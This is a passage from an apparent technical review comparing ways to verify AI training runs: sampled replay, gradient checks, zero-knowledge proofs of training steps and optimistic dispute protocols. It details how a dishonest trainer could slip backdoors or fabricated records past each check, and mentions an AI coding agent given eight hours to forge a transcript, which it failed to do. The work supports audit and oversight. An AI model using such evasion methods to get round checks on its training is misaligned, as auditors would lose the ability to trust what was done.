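The auditor sees only a signed statement that the replays succeeded, so the scheme depends on the attesting program. In the formal proof, a cryptographic method such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine guarantees that the program ran correctly. That would be slow, so the implementation uses white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside deliberately obscure code. Liu and Sharma state the engineering assumption that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, extract its code, or alter it without invalidating the record.

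They also assume that the program makes every step start from the exact weights the previous step produced. The fingerprints alone cannot establish this, because they would still match if the trainer changed the weights between two steps in a way that the projection misses.

The threat model gives the trainer full control at the level of an ordinary user, including the training script, the data and the memory, but a trainer who owns the machine also controls the operating system and the GPU drivers. The attesting program also shares a Python interpreter with the training code. It hashes its own functions at every call and blocks some risky commands, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort. They gave an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a valid but false transcript, and it failed, though they acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. The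 protection may be enough for their public leaderboard of research models, but a company with a very expensive run at stake could put far more effort into breaking the program.

The compiled update function could also hide training data, so the program measures the function's size. The initial weights could carry undeclared information too. The scheme makes no claim about them and requires the auditor to have a copy.

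The certificate supports different claims depending on what else the trainer publishes. If the trainer publishes the training data, the procedure and the weights, an auditor can confirm that the declared data went into the model and that given evaluation data stayed out. If it publishes the weights and the evaluation data but keeps the training data private, the auditor can check only that the evaluation data stayed out. If the public can reach the model only through an API, the certificate supports neither claim, because outsiders have no weights to match to the chain.

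### SciCheck: segments of 50 steps

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who audit one another. One scientist, the trainer, experiments freely, then posts a full description of a run and trains the model as described. The run is divided into segments, which were 50 steps long in the paper's experiments. For each segment, the trainer stores the weights, the optimizer state and the state of any random image changes at the start, along with the order of the batches and the weights at the end. After every epoch, the trainer combines these records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a ledger.

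The auditor draws segments only after the trainer has committed, using randomness generated since then, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. The trainer keeps the drawn segments and deletes the rest, so it never has to store more than one epoch plus the segments drawn so far. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that this takes 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint.

The auditor replays each drawn segment and compares the replayed end weights with the recorded ones. The error is the distance between them divided by the distance the weights moved during the replay. An error of 1 means the recorded weights are as far from the replayed ones as the replayed ones are from the start. To set the tolerance, the auditor trains a model of its own, replays parts of that run, and allows ten times the largest error it finds.

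The tests covered three kinds of small network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and the auditor drew ten segments per run. It rejected every run in which the trainer had flipped gradient signs or corrupted some of the training data, since these attacks affected every segment. In other runs, the trainer skipped the last part of training and invented the records. When the trainer skipped a tenth of the run, 31 to 47 percent of the forgeries passed, depending on the network, but none passed when it skipped half. The auditor wrongly rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs of the image classifier and no honest runs of the other two networks.

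The image classifier results also show that a loose tolerance can let a forgery pass. The classifier's GPU operations are not exactly repeatable, so the tolerance varied between 0.05 and 0.84 from one auditor's run to another. In one case, the auditor drew a segment in which the trainer had computed only the first 35 of 50 steps. The segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

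Another weakness is that if the auditor draws a fixed total of ten segments and reveals them epoch by epoch, the trainer knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest. The experiments did not test this weakness, because they used draws fixed in advance and did not include the ledger. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, as Training Witnesses does for steps. They also point out that the protocol does not yet require each segment to start where the previous one ended, or the last one to end at the submitted model. A trainer could therefore commit segments from an honest run and submit a different model. Comparing the committed hashes at the joins would prevent this.

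Replaying ten segments took at most 1.4 seconds, but the whole audit took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mainly because of the auditor's own reference run. The auditor also uses that run for a statistical test. The trainer reports 15 or 16 statistics for every step, such as the size of the gradient, and the auditor checks whether they look like those of honest training. Nguyen and colleagues found that no such test could detect statistics that the trainer had copied from an earlier epoch and altered slightly. Replay alone did as well as replay and statistics together, or slightly better. Without replay, a record of every step was therefore of little use against forgers, even when it held much more than hashes.

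### OVIG: longer segments and a comparison of gradients

*OVIG* is designed for clients who pay another firm to fine-tune a model. The trainer saves the trainable weights and any optimizer state every s steps, where s is the stride. Each saved state ends one segment and starts the next. The first saved state must match the public starting model and the last must match the delivered model, so the trainer cannot submit segments from an unrelated run.

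After training, the trainer posts Merkle roots of the saved states and the final model on a blockchain. These roots, combined with a later block hash or a value from a public randomness service, determine which segments are replayed. Nobody can know the selection during training, which avoids SciCheck's problem with early draws, but the trainer has to keep all its saved states until the audit. A committee replays the selected segments and decides by majority vote. The trainer loses a deposit if a segment fails.

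OVIG compares gradients instead of using Proof-of-Learning's weight distance, which has to allow large deviations in long segments. The committee computes the gradient on one more batch, both at its own replayed weights and at the trainer's recorded weights. If the two sets of weights differ by a small amount δW, the gradients differ by roughly H·δW, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Weight differences that strongly affect the gradient therefore count for more.

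The committee also sorts the differences by size and requires many percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, to stay below separate limits, instead of reducing them all to a single distance. The limits come from honest replays on different GPUs, with a safety factor of three.

The same formula shows that a change for which H·δW is close to zero will pass, even if it matters on other inputs. A backdoor could in principle be such a change if the batch contains nothing like its trigger. *OVIG* therefore claims to detect only deviations visible in the gradient, and it leaves out attacks on the optimizer state.

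The experiments used the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They mostly trained a small part of each model, such as about 25 million of Qwen's 4 billion weights. At strides between 1 and 4,000, the check caught every instance of four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision, and changing the input data. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest segments when limits taken from one dataset were applied to another.

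In a harder test, the trainer knew the limits and altered each gradient to push the model toward chosen wrong answers as strongly as the check would allow. With no check, this changed 86 of 100 targeted predictions in Qwen. Under OVIG's limits, it changed none at any stride up to 2,000. Under Proof-of-Learning's weight-distance check, the attack on Qwen succeeded in no cases at stride 1, 31 percent at stride 400 and all cases at stride 2,000.

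The success rate here is zero because the trainer stayed within the limits, and the push they allowed was too weak to flip a prediction. It does not mean that the committee rejected every altered run. The attack lasted 100 steps in the main version of this test, so the test does not show whether such pushes could add up over a much longer run. All these results apply only to segments that the committee opens.

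The storage and computation estimates assume a run of a million steps, five committee members and a 5 percent sample. At stride 1, the trainer stores 90.6 tebibytes for just 25 million trainable weights, and training and verification together take 16.5 times as much computation as training alone. At stride 2,000, the figures are 46.5 gibibytes and 1.14 times. The committee replays the same share of steps in both cases, but at stride 1 it has to load and authenticate 50,000 segments instead of 25.

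### What a record of every step adds

| | Training Witnesses | SciCheck | OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment length | 1 step | 50 steps | 1 to 4,000 steps |
| What the trainer stores | Hashes for every step | Full states for one epoch, plus drawn segments | Trainable state at the end of every segment |
| Who replays, and when | A program on the trainer's machine, during the run | The auditor, from segments drawn after each epoch | A committee, after the run |
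| Cost in the tests | At most 1.19 times the running time and 1.11 times the memory | 0.3 to 1.4 seconds of replay, 1.5 to 2.3 retrainings in all | 1.14 times the computation at stride 2,000 and a 5 percent sample |
| Largest model tested | 2.02 billion weights | About 500,000 weights | 4 billion weights, mostly with a small part in training |
| Detection | Near certain for poisoning spread over the run | All gradient and data attacks; 53 to 69 percent of runs with a tenth fabricated | All four shortcuts, in opened segments |

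The clearest advantage of single steps is that the auditor gets more draws for the same amount of replay. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, the auditor can afford to replay 2,000 of them, and replaying a bad step always exposes it. The sampling formula then gives these chances of catching the trainer:

| Segment length | Number of draws | One bad step | 1,000 bad steps in a row | 1,000 bad steps, evenly spread |
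|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2,000 | 2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 50 steps | 40 | 2% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 2,000 steps | 1 | 2% | 2% | 100% |

The segment length makes no difference for a single bad step, and very little for cheating that runs through the whole of training. It matters for cheating that fills one stretch, such as a period of training on a forbidden dataset, because long segments contain that stretch in a few units that the draw can easily miss. (The figures assume that the stretch begins where a segment begins.)

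Short units also allow a tighter comparison. Rerunning a single step on the same machine can reproduce exactly the same bits, whereas SciCheck sometimes had to accept an error of more than half the distance the weights moved during the segment. A good choice of measurement can partly compensate for longer units. OVIG's gradient check still worked at stride 2,000, where the weight distance failed.

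The per-step record in Training Witnesses lets an auditor search every declared batch for a text without receiving the dataset. If the search finds nothing, the text was not in the declared batches, but the evidence that the trainer used only those batches still comes from the 1 percent of steps that the program replayed.

These advantages depend on who replays the step. An outside auditor cannot replay it from Training Witnesses' records, because nobody can recover the weights from a hash of their projection. The program has to replay the step while it still has the weights, and the auditor has to trust the program. To replay single steps independently, an auditor needs the states themselves, which take up as much storage as OVIG reports for stride 1.

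A compromise is to save the state every few steps and replay from the last saved state, as Xia and colleagues do. Liu and Sharma propose this to reduce the time spent copying, and they calculate the best interval. If copying the state takes half as long as a training step and the program checks 1 percent of steps, it should copy the state about every ten steps.

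## One training step proved in zero knowledge: zkDL, Kaizen and VeriLoRA

A zero-knowledge proof lets an outside auditor check a training step without seeing the weights or the data, and without trusting a program on the trainer's machine. The trainer commits to the weights and the batch, and proves that one correct training step turns the old committed weights into the new ones. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) does this for a network with 10 million weights. It is designed for an AI company and a government agency that agree beforehand on the network's structure, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps.

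### A training step as a set of equations

The proof systems in this section calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, which form a finite field. In zkDL, the trainer therefore multiplies each fractional number by 2^16 (65,536) and rounds, so 1.5 becomes 98,304 and 0.25 becomes 16,384. The product of two converted numbers contains this factor twice, so the trainer divides by 65,536 and rounds again, and the proof also covers this rounding. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.25 this way gives 24,576, which stands for 0.375.

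The table gives the training step as equations for the simplest case, a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Aᵢ is the output of layer i, Zᵢ is that output before ReLU, Wᵢ is the weight matrix and η is the learning rate. GA, GZ and GW are the gradients of A, Z and W.

| Part of the step | Equation for layer i |
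|---|---|
| Forward pass, matrix product | Zᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ · Wᵢ |
| Forward pass, ReLU | Aᵢ = ReLU(Zᵢ) |
| Backward pass, from the layer above | GAᵢ = GZᵢ₊₁ · Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ |
| Backward pass, through ReLU | GZᵢ = GAᵢ where Zᵢ is not negative, otherwise 0 |
| Gradient of the weights | GWᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ᵀ · GZᵢ |
| Update | new Wᵢ = Wᵢ − η · GWᵢ |

If the committed tensors satisfy all these equations in every layer, the step is correct. The last line is plain gradient descent. Adam would need more equations for its two running averages and for the square root and division it computes for every weight.

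### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s, lets the auditor check a matrix product at a few random points instead of recomputing it. Suppose the trainer has committed to three matrices and claims that C = A · B:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

Each matrix corresponds to a polynomial that gives the entry in row x and column y when x and y are 0 or 1:

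- A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

The polynomials also have values at all other points. If C really is the product, then C(u, v) = A(u, 0) · B(0, v) + A(u, 1) · B(1, v) for every u and v, so the auditor can test all four entries at once by choosing a random point. With u = 3 and v = 2, the check runs as follows:

1. The trainer states that C(3, 2) = 121 and proves that this value fits its commitment to C.
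2. The trainer sends the polynomial g(w) = A(3, w) · B(w, 2), which is 49 + 21w + 2w². The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
3. The auditor picks a random w, for example 4, and calculates g(4) = 165.
4. The trainer states that A(3, 4) = 11 and B(4, 2) = 15, and proves that both values fit its commitments. The auditor checks that 11 × 15 = 165.

If the trainer had committed to a false C with 51 in the last corner, C(3, 2) would be 127, but the true g(0) and g(1) would still add up to 121. To make them add up to 127, the trainer would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, and the auditor picks w from about 2^254 values, so it practically never picks a point where they agree. The zero-knowledge version also hides the values that the trainer reveals in this example.

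Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms in the sum, so a product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices needs only 12 rounds. The trainer's proving work grows with the size of the matrices, much more slowly than the work of multiplying them. In large models, most of the proving work therefore comes from other functions and the commitments, and matrix products account for only a small part.

### Functions that are not sums or products

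ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, which sums and products alone cannot determine. In zkDL, the trainer therefore commits to the individual bits of each number in Z. If s is the sign bit (1 for a negative number) and z is the rescaled number, the output of ReLU is (1 − s) · z. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same factor, 1 − s. The trainer must also prove that every bit b satisfies b · (b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Without this check, the trainer could use any number as the sign bit and choose the output freely.

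Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use softmax and smoother relatives of ReLU. For these, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use lookup arguments. Trainer and auditor share a table of all permitted pairs of inputs and outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used appears in the table. To do so, it compresses each pair into a single number and counts how often it used each table entry. If sᵢ are the trainer's numbers, tⱼ the table entries and mⱼ the counts, the following must hold at a random point β:

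Σ 1 / (β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ / (β + tⱼ)

If the trainer used 3, 3 and 5 from a table that contains 3, 4 and 5, both sides equal 2/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 5). A number missing from the table would add a term on the left with no match on the right. The tables have 65,536 entries, too few to cover the inputs of softmax. Liao and colleagues therefore split each exponent into five digits, look up each digit in its own table and multiply the results, which works because e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b.

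### zkDL: many layers and steps in one proof

Training computes layers one after another, but a proof doesn't have to follow this order because all the values already exist when the trainer writes it. In zkDL, the trainer commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU and to the weights before and after every step, so the equations of different layers and steps become separate claims about committed tensors. Sun and colleagues stack tensors of the same shape from all layers and many steps, and run one sumcheck over the stack. Stacking 1,024 steps adds only ten rounds to the sumcheck.

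The test used an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 10 million weights, an Nvidia A100 GPU, and a batch size of 64. The table gives averages per training step.

| What the trainer proves together | Proving time | Checking time | Size of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each operation in turn | 49 s | 46 s | 750 kB |
| All layers of one step | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 270 kB |
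| 16 steps | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 61 kB |
| 1,024 steps | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 kB |

The proving time stops falling at 16 steps because the GPU runs out of memory. The commitment size per step keeps falling, because the total size grows only with the square root of the data covered. From one step to 1,024, it falls 31-fold, close to the square root of 1,024 (32).

In return, the trainer has to keep the states of all the steps in a group until it proves them. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 1,024 copies of this network's weights take up about 43 gigabytes, and the same number of copies for a model with a billion weights would take up about 4 terabytes. The auditor's work also grows with the length of the run. At 0.19 seconds per step, checking 85,000 steps, the length of Open-1B's main phase, would take about four and a half hours even for this small network.

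### Kaizen: a proof that the previous proof was valid

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that keeps the auditor's work constant however long the training run is. Kaizen uses a technique called recursive composition. From the second step on, each proof establishes that its step is correct and that the trainer has a valid proof for the previous step. The auditor checks only the last proof, which can be valid only if every step was correct.

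To prove that an earlier proof is valid, the trainer has to write the auditor's checking procedure as equations and prove that the earlier proof passes it. This adds work at every step. Kaizen uses a form of composition designed for sumcheck-based proofs. Abbaszadeh and colleagues found this form to be 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs, with 27 times less memory overhead.

Kaizen's benchmark was VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, trained with a batch size of 16. Proving each training step took 15 minutes. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. The trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance.

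For a run of 85,000 steps, proving would take about 2.4 years with Kaizen and about 20 hours with zkDL. The auditor would need 130 milliseconds to check Kaizen's proof, but hours to check zkDL's. The proving times aren't directly comparable because Kaizen's was measured on VGG-11, a convolutional network. Such a network applies each weight at many positions in an image, so a step involves more arithmetic per weight than in zkDL's classifier.

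### VeriLoRA: fine-tuning with up to 13 billion weights

Networks with 10 million weights are very small by the standards of language models. Liao and colleagues reached 13 billion with VeriLoRA, first called zkLoRA, by proving a kind of training that takes less computation, fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains only two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a width of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

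This matters because the trainer has to commit to every weight that changes, at every step. *zkLLMPoT* reports commitment times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on an A100. With a similar commitment scheme, committing to the new weights in full training of a 13-billion-weight model would take roughly half an hour per step. In LoRA, the trainer needs to commit to the frozen weights only once for the whole run.

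On one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and a single text per batch, proving a step took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Generating commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Liao and colleagues say this time covers commitments to the intermediate values, so most of it would presumably recur at every step.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which shares an author with *zkLoRA*, puts the proving time at about a thousand times that of the training step. Proving is slow partly because the numbers in such a proof are about 256 bits wide, and most GPU provers do not use the fast matrix units that make training efficient. The volume of intermediate values also slows it. For one step of a 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and this works on a single GPU only because the prover handles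 one layer at a time.

The same review reports new measurements of how proving time depends on text length. For a 13-billion-weight model, proving that revealed values fit the commitment to the frozen weights took about 12 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. For the intermediate values, the time for the same task rose from 7 to 68 seconds over that range. The whole proof took 327 seconds at 2,048 tokens. If the time grows in proportion to the number of texts, a batch of 4.7 million tokens, as in Open-1B, would take one GPU more than eight days per step.

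The review also found that checking is slower than Liao and colleagues reported. They give a time of at most 3.7 seconds, whereas *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured times of 14 to 31 percent of the proving time.

### Faster systems of 2025 and 2026

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) combines per-step proofs in a tree and applies the method to recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one element at a time. Proving each step takes 70.1 seconds for a network with 12 million weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 seconds per LoRA step for matrices of width 8 and 31.2 seconds for width 16, with 2,048 tokens. The trainer combines the proofs of 10,000 steps into one proof per epoch, then combines the epoch proofs into one proof for the run, which a laptop checks in 181 milliseconds. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving one epoch would take almost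 two days.

| System | What the trainer proves | Proving time per step | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | All weights of a 10-million-weight classifier, 64 images | 0.86 s | 0.19 s per step |
| Kaizen | All weights of a 10-million-weight classifier, 16 images | 15 min | 1.63 MB and 130 ms for the run |
| SUMMER | All weights of a 12-million-weight recurrent network | 70.1 s | 165 kB and 20 ms for the run |
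| VeriLoRA | LoRA on a 13-billion-weight model, one text | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 3.7 s per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA of width 8, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 s | 4.1 MB and 181 ms for the run |

The last system looks about fifteen times faster than VeriLoRA, but it's unclear how much of the difference comes from a better proof, because *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists the system's model size as not reported and notes that it used two to four GPUs. For training that changes all the weights, the largest network in the table has 12 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Open-1B. Progress since 2023 has mostly come from choosing training methods that change fewer weights and from shortening the final check.

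### What a valid proof tells the auditor

A valid proof covers every operation in the step. Its equations must hold exactly, so the trainer has no tolerance in which to hide a deliberate change. This is the clearest advantage over replay, where a backdoor confined to a few weights can pass as rounding error. The weights and data also stay hidden, and the auditor needs no GPU cluster. Recursive composition extends this assurance to every step of the run.

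The trainer can also prove only some of the steps. According to Liao and colleagues, *VeriML*, an earlier system for linear models and shallow networks, has the trainer commit to the intermediate states and then prove randomly chosen steps. The chance of catching a bad step is the same as for random replay. Proving 299 random steps is usually enough to expose cheating in 1 percent of all steps. At Kaizen's speed, this would take about three days, while proving every step would take years.

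However, secrecy limits what the auditor can conclude about the data. If the trainer puts a benchmark's questions into the committed dataset, the proof will still be valid, because it shows only that the trainer used the dataset it committed to. To rule out particular content, the auditor needs a further proof about the dataset.

As with replay, the starting weights need their own check. For LoRA on a public model, the auditor can check the commitment to the frozen weights against the published weights. When training from scratch, the trainer would have to derive the initial weights from a public seed, as in Proof-of-Training-Data.

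### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

The equations describe fixed-point arithmetic, but large models normally train in floating point. The two can give different results. Suppose a weight is 0.02 and the update is 0.000001. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about two billionths apart, so the weight changes. At zkDL's scale, neighbouring numbers are about 0.000015 apart, so the update rounds to zero. A larger scale would preserve the update but require more bits per number or larger tables.

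A trainer could avoid the mismatch by running the whole training in fixed-point arithmetic. The proof would then apply to the delivered model, but the trainer would have to give up the number formats its software and training settings were designed for. Sun and colleagues saw no overflows with their small classifier, but this is weak evidence that a large language model would avoid them, because its gradients vary far more in size.

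If the trainer instead trains in floating point and proves a fixed-point version afterwards, the two sets of weights differ after the first step and drift further apart, as they do when an auditor replays a run on different hardware. The proof then certifies a run whose final weights differ slightly from the delivered model's. The auditor could accept a small difference after each step, but the trainer could then again hide deliberate changes within that tolerance. Peigné and colleagues avoid converting to fixed point by proving native floating-point values, though only for sampled entries.

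### The equations have to be right

The security guarantees of these systems apply to the circuit, which is cryptographers' term for the complete set of equations. If an equation is missing, a trainer can cheat and still produce a valid proof, as with the unchecked sign bit. If an equation is wrong, the proof certifies the wrong computation.

The description of VeriLoRA shows how easily a circuit could encode the wrong computation. In its transformer layers, the output of the attention part reaches the end of the layer both directly, through an addition, and through the feed-forward part, so the gradient needs a term for each route. The formula that Liao and colleagues print for this gradient has only the feed-forward term. Their code may well compute the gradient correctly, but a circuit that followed the printed formula would accept wrong updates and reject correct ones. An auditor therefore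 has to examine the circuit, or have an expert examine it, before relying on any proof, and repeat this whenever the trainer changes the architecture or the optimizer.

### Proofs about the final model alone

Because proving every training step takes so much computation, *zkLLMPoT* proves a property of the final model instead of the training run. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a kind of text, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer then commits to the final weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer runs the model on these texts and proves the value it obtained.

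This requires one forward pass and no gradients. For 512 tokens on an A100, proving reportedly takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of individual operators on synthetic numbers, not measurements of one complete proof. Softmax accounts for more than half of the total in the smaller models.

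The auditor can use the same method to compare the final model with an earlier checkpoint, check whether the model performs equally well for two groups of people, or test whether its loss on a single text is low enough to suggest memorization. The proof covers a fixed-point copy of the weights, so the gap between fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic remains, but it cannot build up over thousands of training steps.

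A proof of a model's loss on chosen texts can support a claim that the model is good at something. It doesn't show that the weights are close to optimal, because other weights might do better. Even a proof of near-optimality would show little about how the model was trained, since many different runs can produce equally good models. A trainer could have copied the weights from someone else, used forbidden data or used ten times the declared compute, and the result would still pass.

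## Disputes narrowed to one operator: optimistic verifiable training, Verde and TAO

A trainer who uses zero-knowledge proofs has to produce evidence for every step, even if nobody doubts the result. Optimistic verification puts this work off until someone objects. The trainer delivers the model with a commitment to its records, and the client accepts the model unless another party who has repeated the training reports a different result. If that happens, the trainer and that party search for the first point where their computations differ, and a referee recomputes only that point.

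Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the method for ordinary computer programs before it was used in machine learning, and blockchain systems such as Arbitrum use it for computations too large to run on the blockchain. *Game of Coding* (2026) illustrates it with a chain of four small functions, each of which takes the previous one's output. If two parties start from the same input and report different final results, then at least one of the four functions received an input they agree on and returned an output they dispute. One of the parties must have computed that function wrongly, and running it once on the blockchain shows which.

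Training is a much longer chain, but finding the disputed step still takes few comparisons. For a run of 85,000 steps, the parties first compare hashes of their states after step 42,500. If the hashes match, they search the second half; otherwise, they search the first. Each comparison halves the stretch, so 17 comparisons narrow it to a single step. The stretch always begins with a state that both parties accept and ends with one they dispute, so at least one of them computed the remaining step wrongly.

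The trainer can therefore keep coarse records, while the referee judges only a very small piece of the computation. But anyone who objects must first repeat the whole training run.

### A log of rounding decisions

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) apply the search to a client who pays a firm to train a model and later becomes suspicious. The client asks an auditor to retrain the model with the same data, settings and random numbers. At regular intervals, the trainer and the auditor each hash their weights and add the hash to their own Merkle tree. If the two roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, the auditor works down the tree to find two neighbouring hashes where the first matches the trainer's and the second does not. A judge with little computing power can repeat the training between these two points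 and penalize whichever party was wrong. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

Comparing hashes works only if honest runs match exactly. Srivastava and colleagues found that repeated runs matched on GPUs of the same design but not across three different designs, even with PyTorch's deterministic settings. They therefore compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. The differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

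Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted results. Suppose the GPUs round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 where the auditor's computes 2.5001. Ordinary rounding gives 2 and 3, so the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But copying the direction every time would create new errors. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.0001 and the auditor's computes 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor following an instruction to round down would get 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values far enough from the rounded result, and marks all other entries to be ignored.

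With this log, training runs matched bit for bit between every pair of the three GPU types.

| | ResNet-50 (image classifier) | GPT-2 (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Full training on small images | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Log per step at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log per step, packed and compressed | 91 to 96 MB | 18 to 20 MB |
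| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The trainer thus takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. These ratios may understate the slowdown, because Srivastava and colleagues describe the baseline as training without rounding or disk access, and list the delay from higher-precision arithmetic as a separate limitation. Large models usually train in 16-bit formats, which GPUs process much faster than 32-bit or 64-bit formats.

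Storage is a bigger obstacle. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-2's log takes 18 MB per step, while Proof-of-Learning would need 2.78 GB, more than 140 times as much, if it saved the model at every step. But the log, unlike the saved state, grows with the amount of text in a batch. Their GPT-2 batches held only 512 tokens, so the log took about 35 KB per token. At that rate, one of Open-1B's batches of 4.7 million tokens would need a log of about 165 GB. The model's weights and optimizer state take up 19 GB as 32-bit numbers, less than an eighth as much. For a run with large batches, the trainer would use less storage by saving the complete state at every step.

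Almost all of the log is unnecessary. For ResNet-50, the auditor had to correct about 25 values per step out of some 456 million log entries. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that predicting which values will need correcting could shrink the log, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the auditor's computation. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this influence is small because the auditor copies a rounding decision only when its own value is close to the halfway point. A trainer who knew the auditor's GPU could choose among the models that different rounding decisions lead to, but could not aim for an arbitrary backdoor. However, the correction rule they print does not check for closeness to the halfway point. An auditor following it literally would turn 2.9 into 2 if the log said to round down. The trainer could then shift huge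 numbers of values by one unit in the last place, so an auditor should add the missing check.

### Verde: first the step, then the operator

In the Verde protocol by Arun and colleagues, a client gives the same job to two or more trainers, who each perform the whole run. The referee, which can be the client, knows the model's structure, the initial weights and the data, but lacks the compute to train the model. The trainers and referee use software that gives identical bits on different hardware, so they don't need a rounding log.

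In the first phase, the referee finds the first training step on which two trainers disagree. Hashing the state after every step would slow the run. For a model with 8 billion weights, Arun and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per hash of the weights and optimizer state on a CPU. The trainers therefore save only N checkpoints during the run. If their final results differ, each sends the referee the hashes of all N checkpoints at once, which takes fewer rounds than a binary search. The referee finds the first stretch that ends in different hashes. Both trainers then rerun that stretch, saving N checkpoints within it, and the referee compares hashes again. They repeat this until the stretch is a single step.

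In a run of 85,000 steps with N = 100, the first comparison leaves 850 steps. Rerunning these with 100 finer checkpoints leaves about nine, and rerunning those leaves one. Each trainer repeats about 860 steps in total. In general, the repeated share of the run is

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

The table shows how N affects the repeated work and the storage. Arun and colleagues give the repeated work as under 6 percent with a few hundred gigabytes of storage, and under 1.1 percent with a few terabytes, where storage counts only the weights. The last column adds Adam's two averages, which exact reruns also need.

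| Checkpoints N | Share of the run repeated | Steps repeated out of 85,000 | Storage for 8 billion 32-bit weights | Storage including Adam's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | about 4,500 | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 860 | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

In the second phase, the referee looks inside the disputed step. The trainers rerun it and record an entry for every operator in the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update. An entry contains the operator's type and settings, its connections to other operators, and hashes of the tensors that enter and leave it. The commitment to a step is the Merkle root of these entries, so neither trainer can present a different version of the step once the second phase begins. The referee compares the two lists in order and asks both trainers to open the first entry that differs. How it decides depends on what differs:

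1. If the operator, its settings or its connections differ, the referee checks them against the model that the client specified. This would expose a trainer who left out a layer, for example.
2. If the hash of an input differs, the referee traces the input to its source. For a weight or a piece of training data, it asks for a Merkle proof. For the output of an earlier operator, it looks up that operator's entry, on which both trainers already agree.
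3. If only the hash of the output differs, the referee obtains the input tensors, runs the operator and compares the result.

Only the third case requires the referee to recompute anything. Arun and colleagues estimate that judging an operator instead of a whole step reduces the referee's computation and communication by about two orders of magnitude. A dispute can be narrowed further than one operator. For example, the largest matrix product in a transformer's attention block can be split into matrix-vector products that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

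If at least one trainer is honest, the referee will accept the honest result. If all the trainers are dishonest but submit different results, it will accept one of the false results. If they all submit the same false result, no dispute arises, so the referee does not check it.

### The price of identical bits

RepOps is the software that makes the results match. When RepOps multiplies two matrices, the GPU computes many entries of the product in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one at a time in a fixed order. This leaves part of the GPU idle when the matrices are small. RepOps added about 200 percent to the time needed to multiply 256-by-256 matrices.

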